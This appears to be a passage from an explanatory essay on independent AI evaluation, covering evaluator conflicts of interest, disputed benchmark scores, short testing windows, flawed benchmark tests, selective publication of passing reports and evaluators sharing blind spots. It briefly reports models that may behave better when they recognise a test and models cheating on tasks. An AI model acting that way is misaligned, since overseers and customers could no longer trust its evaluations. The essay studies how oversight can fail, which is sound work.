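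An evaluator's other business with a developer can also affect its independence. Anthropic pays Accenture to provide embedded evaluators, and a different part of Anthropic works with Accenture to promote its AI tools to companies. NPR found no mention of this potential conflict in either company's press release. Even if a public fund paid for the evaluation, the promotional work would still give Accenture a reason to keep Anthropic happy.

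Separating the evaluator from the developer reduces the developer's influence over the evaluator but does not remove it. A legal right of access for the evaluator would reduce that influence much further, because the developer could not respond to a critical report by refusing to work with that evaluator again.

### When outsiders find something different

Outside evaluators have found problems that developers missed. In a pilot at Anthropic, METR found weaknesses in the company's monitoring that its staff had not known about. These published successes do not show how often outsiders do better than a developer's own team, because uneventful evaluations attract little attention and developers may have kept critical ones private. No experiment comparable to the Gujarat trial seems to exist for AI.

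Outside evaluators can also get different results from the developer on the same benchmark. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored over 25% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, tested the released version in April 2025 and found that it scored about 10%.

Both results could be correct. Epoch suggested that OpenAI might have used more computing power, better supporting software or a different subset of the problems. The released model also differed from the one OpenAI had announced. Epoch's result was more useful to customers because Epoch tested the product on sale.

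Epoch was not fully separate from OpenAI, which had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems. But Epoch still published a result that made OpenAI's model look worse. A financial tie gives an evaluator a reason to be lenient but does not determine every finding, particularly when the evaluator has a public reputation to protect.

Reuel and colleagues found that disagreements like this are common where several organisations report on the same metric. They are a reason to check the settings and logs rather than assume the outsider is right.

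### When outsiders see too little

SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, had four business days to evaluate OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, one fewer than OpenAI had agreed to. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard notes that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio reduced the scope of its work and disclosed the deadline, NPR reports.

Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

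Limits on the number of questions also make results less precise. If a model answers half of 50 questions correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 14 percentage points. With 400 questions it is about 5 points. An evaluator that only has time for 50 could easily miss a ten-point improvement in a dangerous ability.

Asking more questions does not help if the evaluator is testing the wrong version of the system. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator limited to the public product may never learn whether the model could have answered a question that the safeguards blocked. A developer's staff can switch the safeguards off and work on a test for months, so an internal evaluation may be more accurate than an outside one, even though the staff have a stronger reason to want a good result.

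METR had better access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but its estimates still depended heavily on how it counted cheating. Better access can improve a test without settling every question about what to measure.

Four days may be enough for a separate evaluator to discover that a model gives dangerous answers, since one clear example can show that, but it is rarely enough to support a claim that the model never gives them.

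### A separate evaluator can run a bad test

SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark, gives a model a real bug report from a software project, then runs automatic tests to check the model's repair. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed to solve, 27.6% of the full set. At least 59.4% of the 138 had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

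That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the roughly 500 in the benchmark. OpenAI deliberately examined problems that were difficult for models, so the 59.4% does not generalize to the whole set. But even 16% is large enough to matter when a few points separate the leading models.

The audit also found that leading models had encountered some of the problems in training, which can make scores too high, whereas flawed tests make them too low. OpenAI concluded that the benchmark was no longer a useful measure of coding ability.

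A separate evaluator could have run the benchmark perfectly, published every result and still reached the wrong conclusion. A second evaluator would probably have got a similar score, making the error look more credible. In this case a developer exposed the problem by examining the tests closely, as outside researchers did for τ-Bench Airline.

OpenAI has a stake in such an audit because it competes on the benchmark it advised people to abandon. Outsiders should be able to check each problem and the reasons for calling it flawed.

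If a model recognises a test and behaves better during it than in normal use, inside and outside evaluators will both overestimate its safety. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that researchers are losing the ability to evaluate models that believe nobody is watching.

Alex Mallen of Redwood Research is more optimistic about what tests can show. He told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks in pursuit of goals beyond the task itself. But he said it is very difficult to show that results apply outside the test setting. Records from real use would help show this, and the deployer usually has them.

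### One pass out of five

A vendor can hire five honest, separate evaluators and still mislead its customers by publishing only the best report. Suppose an unsafe system has a 10% chance of passing each evaluation, and the results are independent. The chance that it passes at least one of five is

$$1 - 0.9^5 \approx 41\%$$

The vendor has more than quadrupled its chance of having a pass to advertise, although no evaluator has done anything wrong.

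How much a customer should trust a pass depends on what the vendor left out. Suppose a safe system has a 90% chance of passing each evaluation, and a customer initially thinks the vendor's system is equally likely to be safe or unsafe.

| What the customer knows | Chance of this if the system is safe | Chance of this if it is unsafe | Probability that the system is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor commissioned one evaluation, and the system passed | 90% | 10% | 90% |
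| The vendor commissioned five, and the system passed at least one | Over 99.9% | 41% | 71% |
| The vendor commissioned five, and the system passed exactly one | 0.045% | 33% | About 0.1% |

A customer who sees one pass and assumes it was the only evaluation will be 90% confident the system is safe. If they also see the four failures, they will be almost certain it is unsafe. A right to the published report does not correct this mistake, because the report may describe the pass accurately and omit the failures.

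A right to every record corrects this problem if the right includes unfavourable and abandoned evaluations. A vendor that sees poor early results could cancel the contract before the evaluator writes a report, so a right to finished reports alone would let the vendor hide those results.

People using this right also need to know which evaluations exist. A vendor could register each one with an outside body before testing starts, and the evaluator could separately confirm the registration. Somebody would have to decide what counts as an evaluation. An engineer who informally tests a system on 20 CVs probably should not have to register the test, but a vendor could run a serious trial in private and call it practice to avoid registering it.

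The calculation also assumes that the system stays the same. A vendor's tool might fail four evaluations and deserve to pass the fifth because the vendor fixed a real fault after each failure. Or the vendor might adjust the tool until it passes that particular test. A reader needs the version tested each time, a description of the changes and preferably a final test with new questions to tell these cases apart.

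Critics can select results too. A safe system with a 90% chance of passing each evaluation has a 41% chance of failing at least one of five. A claimant could show a court only that failure, just as the vendor could advertise only a pass. The court should see all five reports and consider how good each test was.

Even complete records cannot reveal the results of tests that nobody ran.

### Evaluators who think alike

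If five evaluators each have a 10% chance of missing an unsafe system's fault, and their mistakes are independent, the system will pass all five evaluations once in 100,000 attempts. But evaluators with similar training and methods are likely to miss the same things. If all five always missed the fault together, the system would pass all five evaluations once in ten attempts. A customer who assumed the evaluations were independent would then be far too confident that the system was safe.

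Evaluators and developers often know each other well. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people involved in one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees. According to NPR, METR recently adopted a conflict-of-interest policy. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification organisations, estimates that the whole field has a few dozen organisations.

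These connections could make an evaluator reluctant to embarrass a friend. They could also affect which tests it thinks of running, even if it is willing to publish bad news. A group that mostly worries about AI systems escaping human control may put little effort into testing for hiring discrimination. If the developer's staff have the same priorities, nobody involved will notice the omission.

Excluding everyone with industry connections could also make evaluation records less reliable, because an evaluator who has never worked near an AI company may not know where its monitoring is likely to fail. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths during their careers.

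Including people with different knowledge and methods would be more useful. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, notes that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can also act as evaluators. For the hiring tool, a labour economist might compare rejected applicants with similar people hired elsewhere, and an immigrant organisation might suggest testing how the tool treats foreign degrees.

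Using different methods matters more than adding evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes rerunning a developer's tests from examining its safety claims with methods the assessor chooses. Rerunning the vendor's original test five times would help confirm the 94% figure, but every rerun would rely on the same assumption that past recruiters had made the right choices. An evaluator who tracked new employees' performance could discover that this assumption was wrong.
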